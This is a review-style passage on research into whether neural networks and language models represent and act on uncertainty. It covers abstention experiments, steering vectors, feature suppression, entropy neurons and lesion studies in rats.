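Transformers also fail at some problems of this kind. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) made networks infer what type of rule had produced the data. In one task, half the sequences used an arbitrary one-to-one mapping of the numbers 0 to 15, and the other half used a rotation, which adds the same amount to every number and wraps round after 15. Suppose the first two pairs are 3 → 5 and 7 → 9. A rotation that fits the first pair must also fit the second, while an arbitrary mapping that fits the first has only a 1 in 15 chance of fitting the second. The second pair therefore raises the probability of a rotation from 50% to 94%, and a third matching pair raises it to 99.5%.

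A small transformer learned to make this inference with an average error of 0.12 bits. But when Dalal and colleagues replaced the numbers with symbols whose meanings changed in every sequence, the error was 1.28 bits, even though each sequence began with a key to the symbols. A network 112 times as large did little better, at 1.17 bits. Transformers also failed when the rule was to multiply and then add, even with ordinary numbers. They succeeded with changing symbols when the rule was a *swap*, in which 3 → 9 implies 9 → 3, because checking a swap requires only matching symbols, while checking a rotation requires arithmetic. The networks approached Bayes' rule only where they had learned to compute the relevant evidence.

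Dalal and colleagues also gave the swap task, as text, to five commercial language models from 2024 and 2025. The models' predictions moved in the right direction as evidence accumulated, but their average errors ranged from 0.55 to 1.07 bits, compared with 0.011 for a small transformer trained on the task. The probability of a swap implied by GPT-4o's predictions was off by 0.18 on average, and the one implied by Claude Sonnet 4.5's was off by 0.50, which is no better than ignoring the evidence.

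These departures may be partly due to how the models were tested. Dalal and colleagues had to estimate the models' probabilities from the five most likely tokens or from 20 sampled answers. The prompt also said only that the function was one-to-one, not that half the functions were swaps, so even a perfect Bayesian would have missed the target if it thought swaps were rare.

### Networks trained on plain errors

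A harder test for the separable view is whether uncertainty appears when a network only has to output a number. In *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, Orhan and Ma (2017) trained small networks on nine tasks, most of them standard in perception research. The inputs were simulated noisy neurons that fired more when the evidence was more reliable, as in a population code. The only feedback was the correct answer on each trial.

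In one of Orhan and Ma's tasks, two groups of neurons each carried a cue to the same quantity, with varying reliability, and the network had to estimate that quantity with as little squared error as possible. The trained networks performed close to the ideal observer. One network was trained only on cues of equal reliability, and it still gave the cues roughly the right weights when one had five times the gain of the other.

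To set these weights, a network must respond to the reliability of each cue, but it doesn't need to record the reliability of its final estimate. Orhan and Ma tested whether a trained network records this anyway by moving its hidden layer, the layer between input and output, into a new network that also received a third cue. They froze the hidden layer's connections and trained the rest of the new network to combine all three cues.

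Suppose the first two cues put the dog at 14.8 degrees and a third puts it at 20 degrees, with a variance of 0.8. If the combined estimate from the first two also has a variance of 0.8, the best answer is halfway, at 17.4 degrees. If its variance is 3.2 instead, the best answer is about 19 degrees. The new network can't get both cases right if the transplanted layer provides only 14.8.

The combined networks performed nearly optimally, so the transplanted layers must have kept information about uncertainty. Orhan and Ma also identified how networks encode this information in tasks like this one. More reliable inputs activated fewer hidden neurons but made the active ones respond more strongly. They concluded that probabilistic inference "emerges naturally" from training on errors.

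### The copycat network

Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, point out that a network could pass the same test without doing any inference in its hidden layer. Their *copycat network* copies its inputs into the hidden layer. The copies contain everything needed to calculate the posterior, so a new network attached to them can learn to combine three cues well.

Kalburge and Lengyel call the underlying mistake the *readout fallacy*: concluding that neurons compute with a posterior because a decoder can extract one from their activity. The decoder may have done the inference itself. They propose that a probabilistic representation must meet two conditions:

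- *Sufficiency*: it contains all the information in the inputs about the posterior.
- *Minimality*: it contains as little other information about the inputs as possible.

In the dog example, ten spikes from hearing centred on 10 degrees and 40 from sight centred on 16 give a posterior centred on 14.8 degrees with a variance of 0.8. The posterior would be the same if hearing had produced the 40 spikes at 16 degrees and sight the ten at 10. A hidden layer that contained only the posterior would therefore respond identically in the two cases. The copycat's hidden layer is sufficient, but it would respond differently in each case, so it is not minimal.

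To measure both properties, Kalburge and Lengyel train one probe to recover the posterior from the hidden layer and another to recover the original inputs. A representation passes if the first probe does well and the second does badly. They call this test the *functional information bottleneck*. The usual measure of shared information is very hard to estimate in neural networks, so they measure what a trained probe can recover instead.

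They applied it to three of Orhan and Ma's tasks and trained every network on squared error. In the two tasks without a time dimension (combining two cues and adding two locations), the probes recovered the posterior reasonably well. But they also recovered the inputs about as well as they did from the copycat, so the networks had rearranged their inputs without compressing them into a posterior.

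Some networks even lost information about uncertainty during training. When Kalburge and Lengyel trained networks on weak signals and tested them on stronger ones, the hidden layers at first contained good information about the posterior, then gradually lost some of it. By the end of training, the probes did about as well as a *mean-oracle*, which uses the true centre of the posterior but assumes the same width on every trial. This was clearest in the cue-combination task.

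This outcome does not fit well with a simple version of either view. To find the centre of the posterior, a network has to give more weight to the more reliable cue, so reliability shapes the answer. Yet its hidden layer may no longer encode how reliable that answer is. Uncertainty can therefore play a part in the answer even when a probe of the layer finds no trial-by-trial uncertainty.

The third task was to track a moving target from noisy readings, the problem a Kalman filter solves. The noise level differed between trials, and the recurrent networks had to infer it. They tracked the target accurately, but probes recovered the posterior considerably less well from them than from a copycat with a limited memory, and did worse as training went on. A network with only five hidden neurons did not compress its inputs into a posterior, although Kalburge and Lengyel had expected that it would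 have to.

Minimality is a demanding standard, and Kalburge and Lengyel accept that a network that might be used for other tasks can benefit from keeping details irrelevant to the present one. They therefore also define a weaker standard, which requires only that a simple linear readout can extract the posterior without the irrelevant details. For cue combination, the networks met this standard, but so did the copycat, because adding up spikes is enough to meet it. For adding two locations, training did not make the posterior easier to read out linearly. For tracking, there was little sign of a linear code.

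The results count against Orhan and Ma's claim that such training naturally produces probabilistic representations, but they don't show that the networks ignored uncertainty. A network, like the single-celled organism Rahnev and Block describe, can depend on a signal of reliability without representing a probability distribution.

### Does the loss function explain the difference?

The transformers produced nearly perfect posteriors, while the networks that Kalburge and Lengyel tested mostly didn't form them. One possible explanation is that they were trained for different things. If the correct answer has a mean of μ and a variance of σ², a network that answers m has an average squared error of

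σ² + (μ − m)²

The first term is the same whatever the network answers, so the network is rewarded only for getting the mean right. If the mean is 14.8 in two cases, distinguishing a variance of 0.8 in one from 3.2 in the other does not lower its loss. Log loss, by contrast, rewards a network for getting the whole distribution right.

This explanation fits the networks that came to resemble a mean-oracle well, but it fits other results less well. Squared error can also reward probabilities, as it does in the Brier score. If the target is 1 when a dog is present and 0 when one isn't, the mean of the target is the probability that a dog is present. Orhan and Ma found that their networks' outputs approached the posterior on classification tasks under either loss. Whether training produces probabilities may therefore depend on whether the correct output is itself a probability.

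In tracking tasks, even a network that has to report only the mean could benefit from representing its current uncertainty, which determines how much weight the next reading deserves. Orhan and Ma took this as evidence that their tracking networks represented uncertainty, but the networks in the later study encoded it poorly. In Orhan and Ma's task, reliability changed at every step and the input neurons signalled it. In the later study, reliability stayed constant within a trial, so a network may have lost little by using nearly constant weights. Log loss can't be the whole explanation either, since the LSTM failed on hidden Markov models and transformers failed on rotations with changing symbols.

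A recurrent network has to carry whatever it needs from the past in its hidden state. A transformer has less need to compress the past into a belief state, because it can use attention to look back at every earlier token. Shai and colleagues concede that the theoretical case for belief states is much less obvious for transformers than for recurrent networks.

The studies also applied different tests. Agarwal and colleagues compared outputs with the correct posterior, while Kalburge and Lengyel examined what information the hidden layers kept. A transformer with perfect outputs might well fail the minimality test, because its residual stream can carry details of the input alongside a belief state. Kalburge and Lengyel leave transformers and the effect of the loss function to future work. A direct test would train the same network twice on the same data, once to report the mean and once the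 whole distribution, and then apply both probes to each version. If only the second version compressed its inputs into a posterior, the loss function would be the likely cause.

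## Whether networks act on their uncertainty

A network can contain information about its uncertainty without fully using it, as Balcells and colleagues found in the language models they tested. To show that a network uses its uncertainty estimate, researchers have to find a decision that depends on it. Most have studied the decision whether to answer, since a model that acts on its uncertainty should say "I don't know" more often when it is less sure.

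### Four phases of abstention

The most thorough of these experiments is the abstention study by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues. They gave 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers, to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 80B and DeepSeek 671B. The study had four phases:

- *Baseline*: the models had to pick one of the four answers. Kumaran and colleagues recorded the token probability of the chosen answer, rescaled to match the model's accuracy on other questions. They also asked each model to rate its answer in words.
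- *Free abstention*: the same questions came with a fifth option, not answering. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did.
- *Steering*: Kumaran and colleagues raised or lowered a confidence signal inside Gemma, the only one of the four models they steered.
- *Instructed thresholds*: the prompt told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated level. Otherwise they were to choose the fifth option, which now meant asking a better-informed model for help.

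In the free-abstention phase, the models declined more often when their baseline confidence had been low. Kumaran and colleagues described this with a soft threshold. For Gemma, on a question of average difficulty, the fitted curve is

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp(5.57 × confidence − 2.14))

Gemma therefore abstains 61% of the time when its confidence is 30% and 23% of the time when its confidence is 60%. Its implicit threshold is 38%, the confidence at which it abstains half the time.

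GPT-4o's confidence affected whether it abstained about ten times as much as any of the other predictors, which were the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, and how easily a Wikipedia search turned up relevant text. But confidence left most of the variation in abstention unexplained. On a scale from 0 (no help in predicting abstention) to 1 (perfect prediction), confidence scored 0.11, and all the predictors together scored 0.14.

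The instructed thresholds also changed the models' behaviour, but not exactly as the prompt asked. A model that is 80% sure should answer unless the required confidence is above 80%. The last column of the table gives the required confidence at which each model, when 80% sure, was equally likely to answer or ask for help.

| Model | Abstained when free to | Implicit threshold | Switching point at 80% confidence |
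|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 38% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 77% | 46% |
| Qwen 80B | 44% | 68% | 67% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 74% | 76% |

All four were too cautious at this level of confidence, and only DeepSeek came close to following the instruction. (GPT-4o's implicit threshold is doubtful, because the coefficients that Kumaran and colleagues report for confidence alone put it at 56%.)

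In all four models, verbal confidence helped to predict abstention even after controlling for token probability, in both the free-abstention and the instructed-threshold phases. Yet verbal confidence predicted whether an answer was right less well than token probability did, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 compared with 0.63 to 0.75. So its contribution to predicting abstention doesn't seem to come from better information about the answer.

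### What the steering vector contained

Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma to test whether confidence affects abstention, because a correlation between the two doesn't show causation. They built the steering vector by contrasting two sets of 25 questions that Gemma had answered correctly in the free-abstention phase. The chosen answer was far more probable than the fifth option in one set, and the two were close in probability in the other.

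They then added or subtracted this vector while Gemma worked through 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of them. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised that to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%.

The effects are large, but it is not clear what the vector represents. In the high-confidence set, the best answer had an average probability of 64% and the fifth option 12%. In the low-confidence set, the figures were 29% and 27%. The sets therefore differ both in Gemma's confidence in its answer and in how likely it was to abstain, so adding the vector might simply make the fifth option less likely.

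Kumaran and colleagues ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate quantity. They attributed 67.1% of the steering effect to a shift in confidence and 26.2% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into abstention. The ambiguity remains, because they measured the shift in confidence as the rise in the best answer's probability minus the rise in the fifth option's. Gemma always picked the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the fifth option was more probable than the best answer, which makes the intermediate quantity very nearly the same as the outcome.

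Suppose a vector only made the fifth option more likely. Without steering, Gemma gave its best answer a probability of 37% on average and the fifth option 25%. If the vector raised the fifth option to 45% and the other options shrank in proportion, the best answer would fall to 27%. Gemma would abstain, and the analysis would record a 30-point loss of confidence, although the vector carried no information about the answer.

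The other phases partly answer this objection. Baseline confidence predicted abstention in every model, and it can't reflect an inclination towards the fifth option because there was no fifth option at that stage. However, the study didn't intervene on baseline confidence, and what it did intervene on may not be confidence alone.

Gemma's activations give further reason for doubt. Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on the last token before the answer in the baseline phase. The probes separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly worse than token probability. The same activations were much better at predicting which questions Gemma would later decline, with an AUROC of 0.77 even after controlling for token probability and verbal confidence. Gemma seems to have had some disposition to decline a question before it had the option, and that disposition was not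 simply an estimate of whether it would be right.

### Commitment or correctness

Kumaran investigated this possibility and found that a model's verbal confidence predicts whether it will stand by its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. The difference in AUROC averaged 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale, but was close to zero for token probability.

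A difference like this can arise even if confidence only estimates correctness. A university might admit everyone who scores above 70 on an entrance exam. The score would then predict admission perfectly and later grades only roughly, even though the exam was designed to measure only ability. In the same way, verbal confidence would predict commitment better than it predicts correctness if models committed to every answer whose confidence passed some level.

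Kumaran removed the part of verbal confidence that overlaps with token probability, which tests this explanation. If the remainder were only noise in an estimate of correctness, it should have predicted nothing. In models that answered without reasoning, it predicted commitment with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, about chance. The test assumes that token probability captures most of the information about correctness in verbal confidence. That is reasonable for these models, but less so for models that reason first, because their uncertainty is spread over many tokens. In those models, verbal confidence also predicted commitment better than correctness in 15 of 16 cases.

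Kumaran also examined Gemma 4 31B's activations just after it had answered, before any mention of abstaining. A probe predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while the best probe for correctness reached about 0.66. The two probes used almost unrelated directions in the activations. At the end of the question, before Gemma had answered, the abstention probe reached only 0.68, so most of this signal appears with the answer or after it.

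A further steering experiment avoided the problem with the earlier vector. Kumaran built one vector from answers with high and low verbal confidence and another from answers with high and low token probability, using only answers from a phase with no option to abstain. Kumaran then removed from each vector the part it shared with the other. Steering Gemma 4 towards low verbal confidence made it abstain more, while steering it towards high verbal confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it rarely abstained anyway. The token-probability vector also changed how often it abstained.

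Token probability and the verbal-confidence vector both seem to influence whether a model abstains. The token-probability result is better evidence that models act on uncertainty about their answers, because token probability is the measure that tracks correctness. The verbal-confidence vector can't encode a preference for a fifth option, since that option wasn't there, but it may still encode a readiness to stand by an answer.

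### When models ignore their confidence

A model can also reveal its confidence without reporting it. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) had models play a game in which they either answered each question themselves or passed it to a teammate whose record they had seen. To maximise the team's score, a model had to keep the questions it was likely to get right.

Many models acted on their uncertainty to some extent, but the effect was weak. Ackerman measured the correlation between getting a question right alone and choosing to answer it rather than delegate it to a teammate, after allowing for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the correlation never exceeded 0.3. But a model can only act on its confidence, which is an imperfect guide to correctness. When Ackerman used the spread of the model's token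 probabilities in place of correctness, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record, which would hide any ability to act on their confidence.

The results are worse when the stakes change. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, offered models 1 point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. If a model's confidence is c, answering is worth c − (1 − c)λ on average, so it should answer only if

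c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, the model should answer if it is at least 50% sure. That threshold rises to 91% with a penalty of 10 and 99% with a penalty of 100. But the models kept answering almost everything as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where they were mostly wrong. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

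Wang and colleagues also applied the formula themselves to the models' stated confidence, which improved all ten models' scores on that exam. They conclude that the models had useful information about their uncertainty but didn't act on it. However, the information seems not to have been very useful on that exam. In their results, at penalties of 10 or more, all ten models still scored below zero on average with the formula, so they would have done better by abstaining every time.

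These findings seem to conflict with the instructed-threshold phase, where the prompt did change how often models abstained. One difference is that Kumaran and colleagues told the models what confidence was required, while Wang and colleagues left them to work it out from the penalty. Wording also matters, since Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80% when given the prompt that worked for GPT-4o. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain most reliably.

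*TRAPSBench* (2026) found a similar dependence on the prompt in Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes images and video as well as text. Under the standard prompt, steering the model towards abstention raised its abstention rate on answerable questions from 0% to 1%. Under a prompt that guided it, the same steering raised the rate from 11% to 54%. A vector taken from badly posed questions about intact videos also made the model abstain when the uncertainty was visual, and a vector taken from visual uncertainty made it abstain on badly posed questions. This suggests the model has a fairly general signal that a question can't be answered, which the standard prompt keeps from affecting its behaviour. Not every model family showed this blocking effect.

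### Persisting and backtracking

Abstention is a decision about an answer the model has finished or is about to give. A model that reasons at length also has to decide whether to continue with its current approach. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a signal behind that decision in Qwen3-8B.

Jiang and colleagues started with 300 artificial conversations about a guessing game. In each one, a player rewrote paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and received +1 or −1 after every attempt. They took the first paragraph written after the player discovered the rule and compared Qwen's activations before and after the word or symbol that satisfied it. The average difference is the *value axis*, which they interpret as the model's estimate of whether its current approach will succeed.

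The axis also tracked confidence in tasks unrelated to the game. On competition maths problems, activations lay further along it when Qwen later said that its answer was correct, and they dropped sharply just before Qwen wrote something like "Wait" or "Actually" and changed course. Steering Qwen up the axis made it backtrack less and rate its partial solutions more favourably, while steering it down did the opposite. The effect on "yes" answers reversed when Qwen was asked whether the solution was *incorrect*, so steering wasn't just making it more agreeable.

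Kumaran and colleagues had suggested that reasoning models might use a confidence signal to decide when to backtrack, and this is the most direct evidence for it so far. But Jiang and colleagues identified backtracking using a list of phrases, so steering may partly have changed how often Qwen wrote "Wait" rather than how often it reconsidered. They also ran most of their tests on one small model, and they acknowledge that the axis may contain features specific to the guessing game.

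The axis also responds to things that have no bearing on success, so it is not a clean estimate of the probability of being right. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of Qwen to prefer a particular word, such as "keyboard", when choosing from a list. Afterwards the preferred word tended to lie further up the axis. When they told 20 of these models to use their preferred word in the names of functions and variables, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as Qwen did when pushed up the axis.

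In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) built their directions from vocabulary instead of behaviour. They collected words that express doubt or certainty and sorted them into four categories: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. They used the Jacobian lens, which Komanduri and colleagues used to measure fragility, to find the direction inside the network that promotes each word. They then subtracted the certainty directions from the doubt directions to get one vector per category.

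The resulting signal contains some information about errors. Braun and colleagues measured how strongly three reasoning models' activations pointed towards doubt at the end of their reasoning. This measure separated wrong answers from right ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.68, even among responses of similar length. Wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning, so length alone reached an AUROC of 0.69 across all responses, but only 0.52 among those of similar length.

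When Braun and colleagues added the ambiguity vector partway through a model's reasoning, the model expressed less confidence in that reasoning. They could also make models hesitate over simple questions. The vectors weren't built from abstention trials, so they can't contain a learned preference for an "I don't know" option. But they are, by construction, directions that make a model more likely to write words of doubt. Once a model has written that something is ambiguous, it will tend to keep expressing doubt, whether or not it normally uses that direction to track its uncertainty. Braun and colleagues also demonstrated the effect only through examples, without measuring how often it occurred or whether it changed the models' accuracy.

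### Deciding whether to answer and deciding what to answer

These experiments are good evidence that language models use signals related to uncertainty, at least under some prompts. They don't establish the integral view, because a signal can determine whether a model answers "Canberra" or "I don't know" without having helped it arrive at "Canberra". The same applies to a signal that determines whether a model asks another model for help.

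The steering results for Gemma 3 fit this description, since steering changed how many questions the model answered far more than how accurately it answered them. When Kumaran and colleagues pushed its confidence up as far as they could, Gemma answered 93% of the questions and got 53.7% of those right. In the baseline phase, when it had to answer every question without steering, it got 55.1% right. Under the strongest push towards low confidence, accuracy was 59.2%, but Gemma answered only a third of the questions, so it was probably leaving out harder ones.

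However, choosing an answer and deciding whether to give it are not completely separate. Adding the fifth option changed which of the four real answers Gemma favoured on 22% of the questions it answered and 33% of those it declined. The new prompt also differed in other ways, which may explain some of these changes. But the result suggests that Gemma evaluates the answers differently when it can abstain, and does so more often when it is unsure.

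Backtracking is a stronger candidate for uncertainty that shapes the answer, because a doubt about an early step can change the final answer. The value axis may represent such doubts, but Jiang and colleagues measured only how steering affected backtracking, stated confidence and code style, not whether the final answers were right. Qwen might make more mistakes when it backtracks less, or it might reach the same answers in fewer words.

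## Whether removing uncertainty damages performance

The integral view predicts that removing a network's uncertainty makes its answers worse, whereas the separable view predicts only that the network gets worse at estimating whether they are correct. Researchers have tested this on language models, and neuroscientists ran similar tests on rats and monkeys a decade earlier. Most of the results seem to favor the separable view, but few of the experiments removed only uncertainty.

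### Suppressing uncertainty features

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, ran the most direct version of the test on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Llama's residual stream holds 4,096 numbers at each position, and the autoencoder learns 32,768 features for it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once, which tends to make each feature easier to interpret. To suppress a feature, Patel and colleagues subtracted its contribution from the residual stream at the last position of the prompt and let the model continue.

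They gave the models about 7,000 multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and measured the entropy of the probabilities of the four answers. They counted the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, and left out the rest. Splitting each of these by whether the answer was right gave four groups, which they used to sort the features:

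- *Uncertainty features* were more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right answers.
- *Incorrectness features* were more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right answers.
- *Mixed features* met both conditions.

Llama had 700, 255 and 102 of these, respectively. Patel and colleagues then suppressed up to five features of each kind in every layer, one at a time.

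Suppressing incorrectness features barely changed accuracy. Of the 137 that Patel and colleagues tested in Llama, 68% had almost no effect when suppressed, and the average change was −0.03 percentage points. These features seem to track errors without influencing the answer. However, their classification depends heavily on how the questions are split. When Patel and colleagues split them at the median entropy instead, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features kept that classification, and most of the others became mixed.

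Suppressing uncertainty features, by contrast, lowered accuracy by as much as 10.2 points in Llama and 8.7 points in Gemma. Patel and colleagues conclude that these features are "functionally essential", which would strongly support the view that uncertainty is integral to reasoning.

### How essential they are

Their own results don't support such a strong word. For 63 of the 160 uncertainty features they tested in Llama, suppressing the feature lowered entropy without lowering accuracy. Suppressing all 63 together barely changed accuracy, although it lowered average entropy by 0.38 from a normal level of about 0.82. The other 97 weren't all essential either, because that group also includes any feature whose suppression didn't lower entropy.

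The features whose removal does the most damage may also carry part of the answer. The worst one in Llama was in layer 31, the last layer, after which almost no computation remains that could use an uncertainty signal. Suppose a model's logits are 3.0 for answer B, 2.8 for C, 2.5 for A and 0 for D. A feature that adds 1 to both B and C might be especially active on questions where those two answers are close, so it would look like an uncertainty feature. Removing it lowers B to 2.0 and C to 1.8, and the model answers A. The answer changes because the model lost evidence for B, not because it lost uncertainty about B. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their uncertainty features may encode other things, such as a question's difficulty or subject.

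There is no random control for the uncertainty features either, so it isn't clear how much accuracy Llama would lose if they suppressed other active features in its last layers. They did run this control for the mixed features. They chose mixed features that passed the same screen, suppressed them together, and tested the models on 7,000 new questions:

| Features suppressed | Llama accuracy | Llama entropy | Gemma accuracy | Gemma entropy |
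|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.91% | 0.824 | 67.65% | 0.529 |
| Random, after the same screen | 61.96% | 0.818 | 67.63% | 0.528 |
| Selected mixed features | 63.01% | 0.205 | 67.85% | 0.278 |

In Llama, suppressing 55 mixed features removed 75% of the entropy and raised accuracy by 1.1 points, or about 77 more right answers. Suppressing the same features also slightly raised accuracy on two other question sets, ARC-Challenge and RACE.

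When Patel and colleagues screened the mixed features on entropy alone, 86 passed. Suppressing those lowered entropy by 0.60, almost the same as the 0.62 from the 55 features, but this time accuracy fell by 10.8 points. If losing uncertainty were what damaged answers, the two interventions should have done similar damage. The extra features seem to have carried something else the model needed.

The suppression did leave Llama badly overconfident, as the separable view would predict. An average entropy of 0.205 over four options means that the top answer's average probability was at least 85%, but Llama got only 63% right.

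But low entropy in the output doesn't show that the network had no uncertainty while computing its answer. Patel and colleagues changed activations only at the last position, after Llama had processed the question and the four options, so any weighing of evidence at earlier positions had already happened.

### Neurons that lower confidence

Language models also contain individual neurons that adjust confidence and mostly leave the answer alone, as Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. Researchers had already noticed that a few neurons in the last layer of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, have unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on any token's logit. Training penalises large weights, so the weights of these *entropy neurons* should have shrunk if they did nothing useful.

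After the last layer, a transformer *normalises* the residual stream, which roughly means dividing the vector by its own length. The output layer then converts the result into logits. In GPT-2 Small, the output layer gives almost no weight to about a dozen of the 768 directions in the residual stream, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely along these. Their output makes the vector longer while adding almost nothing to the logits, so normalisation shrinks the rest of the vector.

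Suppose the part of the vector that the output layer reads has a length of 1, and an entropy neuron adds a part of length 1.73 at right angles to it. The total length is

√(1² + 1.73²) ≈ 2

and the normalisation halves every logit. If three tokens had logits of 4, 2 and 0, they now have 2, 1 and 0. The probability of the top token drops from 0.87 to 0.67, but the ranking stays the same. Engineers get the same effect from outside the network by setting the temperature to 2.

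To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed the activity of single neurons at its average value, first normally and then with the normalisation held constant. Holding it constant removed a substantial part of the effect of fixing each of six entropy neurons, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They found entropy neurons in several model families, up to the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, where ablating them changed the entropy of the output but rarely the top token.

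To find out when a model uses entropy neurons, Stolfo and colleagues also gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat, which the model can predict very confidently by copying. One of these neurons reduced that confidence. When they capped its activity at its average over the first 100 tokens, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the same neuron raised the loss slightly when the model was right and prevented very large losses when it was confidently wrong.

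So whether removing entropy neurons damages performance depends on the measure. The model picks the right token almost as often without them, but its log loss is worse, because log loss also depends on the probabilities the model assigns.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) later disabled the whole mechanism by fine-tuning GPT-2 models while gradually replacing the normalisation with division by a constant. Ablating the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium then no longer affected its loss. The model had become overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions was 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original, and its calibration error rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Yet the loss of the four models they modified was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher on their cleanest test set. Because the normalisation affects every layer, the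 experiment doesn't isolate the effect of entropy neurons, and Baroni and colleagues suspect that the overconfidence has other causes too.

Entropy neurons also don't account for all differences in confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that models have largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, so these neurons can't explain why confidence changes during post-training.

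Entropy neurons, like temperature scaling, show that confidence can change without changing the choice of token. They do not show that the network made that choice without using uncertainty. Halving the logits 4, 2 and 0 gives 2, 1 and 0, which leaves the second token halfway between the other two, so the logits still carry information about how close the tokens were. Entropy neurons also act in the last layer, so they cannot show whether earlier layers used uncertainty.

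A change that preserves the ranking can still matter when a model generates more than one token. In the example above, a model that samples its tokens would generate something other than the top-ranked token 33% of the time instead of 13%. Over a long chain of reasoning, that could easily lead to a different answer.

### Erasing the direction of correctness

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions. In five models, they erased the direction that best separated true answers from false ones. The probes' AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.51, which is chance.

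Cho and colleagues showed that a probe needs the direction to detect errors. They call the direction "necessary", but they didn't measure whether erasing it made the models' answers worse. They did measure answers in their steering experiment. Without steering, Qwen2-7B got 56% of the questions wrong. Pushing its activations towards "incorrect" raised this to 61%, and pushing them towards "correct" lowered it to 52%. Over the same range, a random direction moved the error rate by only 0.8 points, and a direction at right angles to the learned one moved it by 0.3. The learned direction therefore influences the model's answers, but the experiment doesn't show how well the model would perform without it.

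Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, measured accuracy after erasing a direction from a model's activations. Liu took medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in at least six out of ten attempts, and found the direction by subtracting the average activations for attempts where its reasoning went wrong from those for right attempts. Liu then erased this direction in layer 16 and ran the model on 1,273 test questions. The erasure corrected 131 answers and made 177 correct answers wrong, which lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Erasing ten random directions, one at a time, raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

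This is some of the better evidence for the integral view, because the erasure made the answers themselves worse, and by more than a typical random erasure did. But the effect is small and depends on how one defines the direction. A version of the erasure that adjusted for how much activations vary within each group lowered performance by 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

Liu suggests that correct reasoning may require the error signal, or that the signal may merely share a direction with other things the model needs. Some sharing seems likely, since about 88% of the direction overlapped with a general difference between right and wrong attempts. Steering the model along this shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 points, so that part is not a simple control for correctness.

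Correctness directions are also different from uncertainty. In four of the models Cho and colleagues tested, output entropy separated right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.51 or 0.52, while probes reached 0.80 to 0.94. When a model confidently repeats a misconception, its activations can still distinguish the false answer from the true one, and erasing that information is not the same as erasing the model's uncertainty.

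### Silencing brain areas in rats and monkeys

Animal experiments have produced a cleaner separation. Lak, Costa and colleagues trained rats to smell a mixture of two odours and go left or right depending on which was stronger (*Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, 2014). If the rats chose correctly, they received water after a random delay of 0.5 to 8 seconds. They got no signal after a wrong choice, so they had to decide how long to wait before giving up and starting again. On 10 to 15% of correct trials, the researchers withheld the water to measure how long the rats would wait.

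A rat should wait longer when it is more confident. If C is its confidence, τ is the typical delay and κ is the rate at which it could earn rewards elsewhere, the best time to wait is

τ log[C/(1 − C) × (1 − κτ)/(κτ)]

If τ is 1.5 seconds and κτ is 0.1, a rat that is 90% sure should wait 6.6 seconds, and one that is 60% sure should wait 3.9 seconds. The rats' behaviour fitted this pattern well. They waited longer after correct choices than after wrong ones, and the difference grew as the odours became easier to tell apart.

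Lak and colleagues then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the orbitofrontal cortex of four rats. This area at the front of the brain helps to predict rewards. The rats chose as accurately as before and waited just as long on average, but their waiting times became less predictive of whether they had chosen correctly. They gave up sooner after correct choices and waited longer after errors, whereas a general loss of patience would have shortened both waits.

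In two other rats, the injections accidentally reached the piriform cortex, which processes smells, and these rats did become less accurate. They served as a control, showing that the task could reveal impaired choices.

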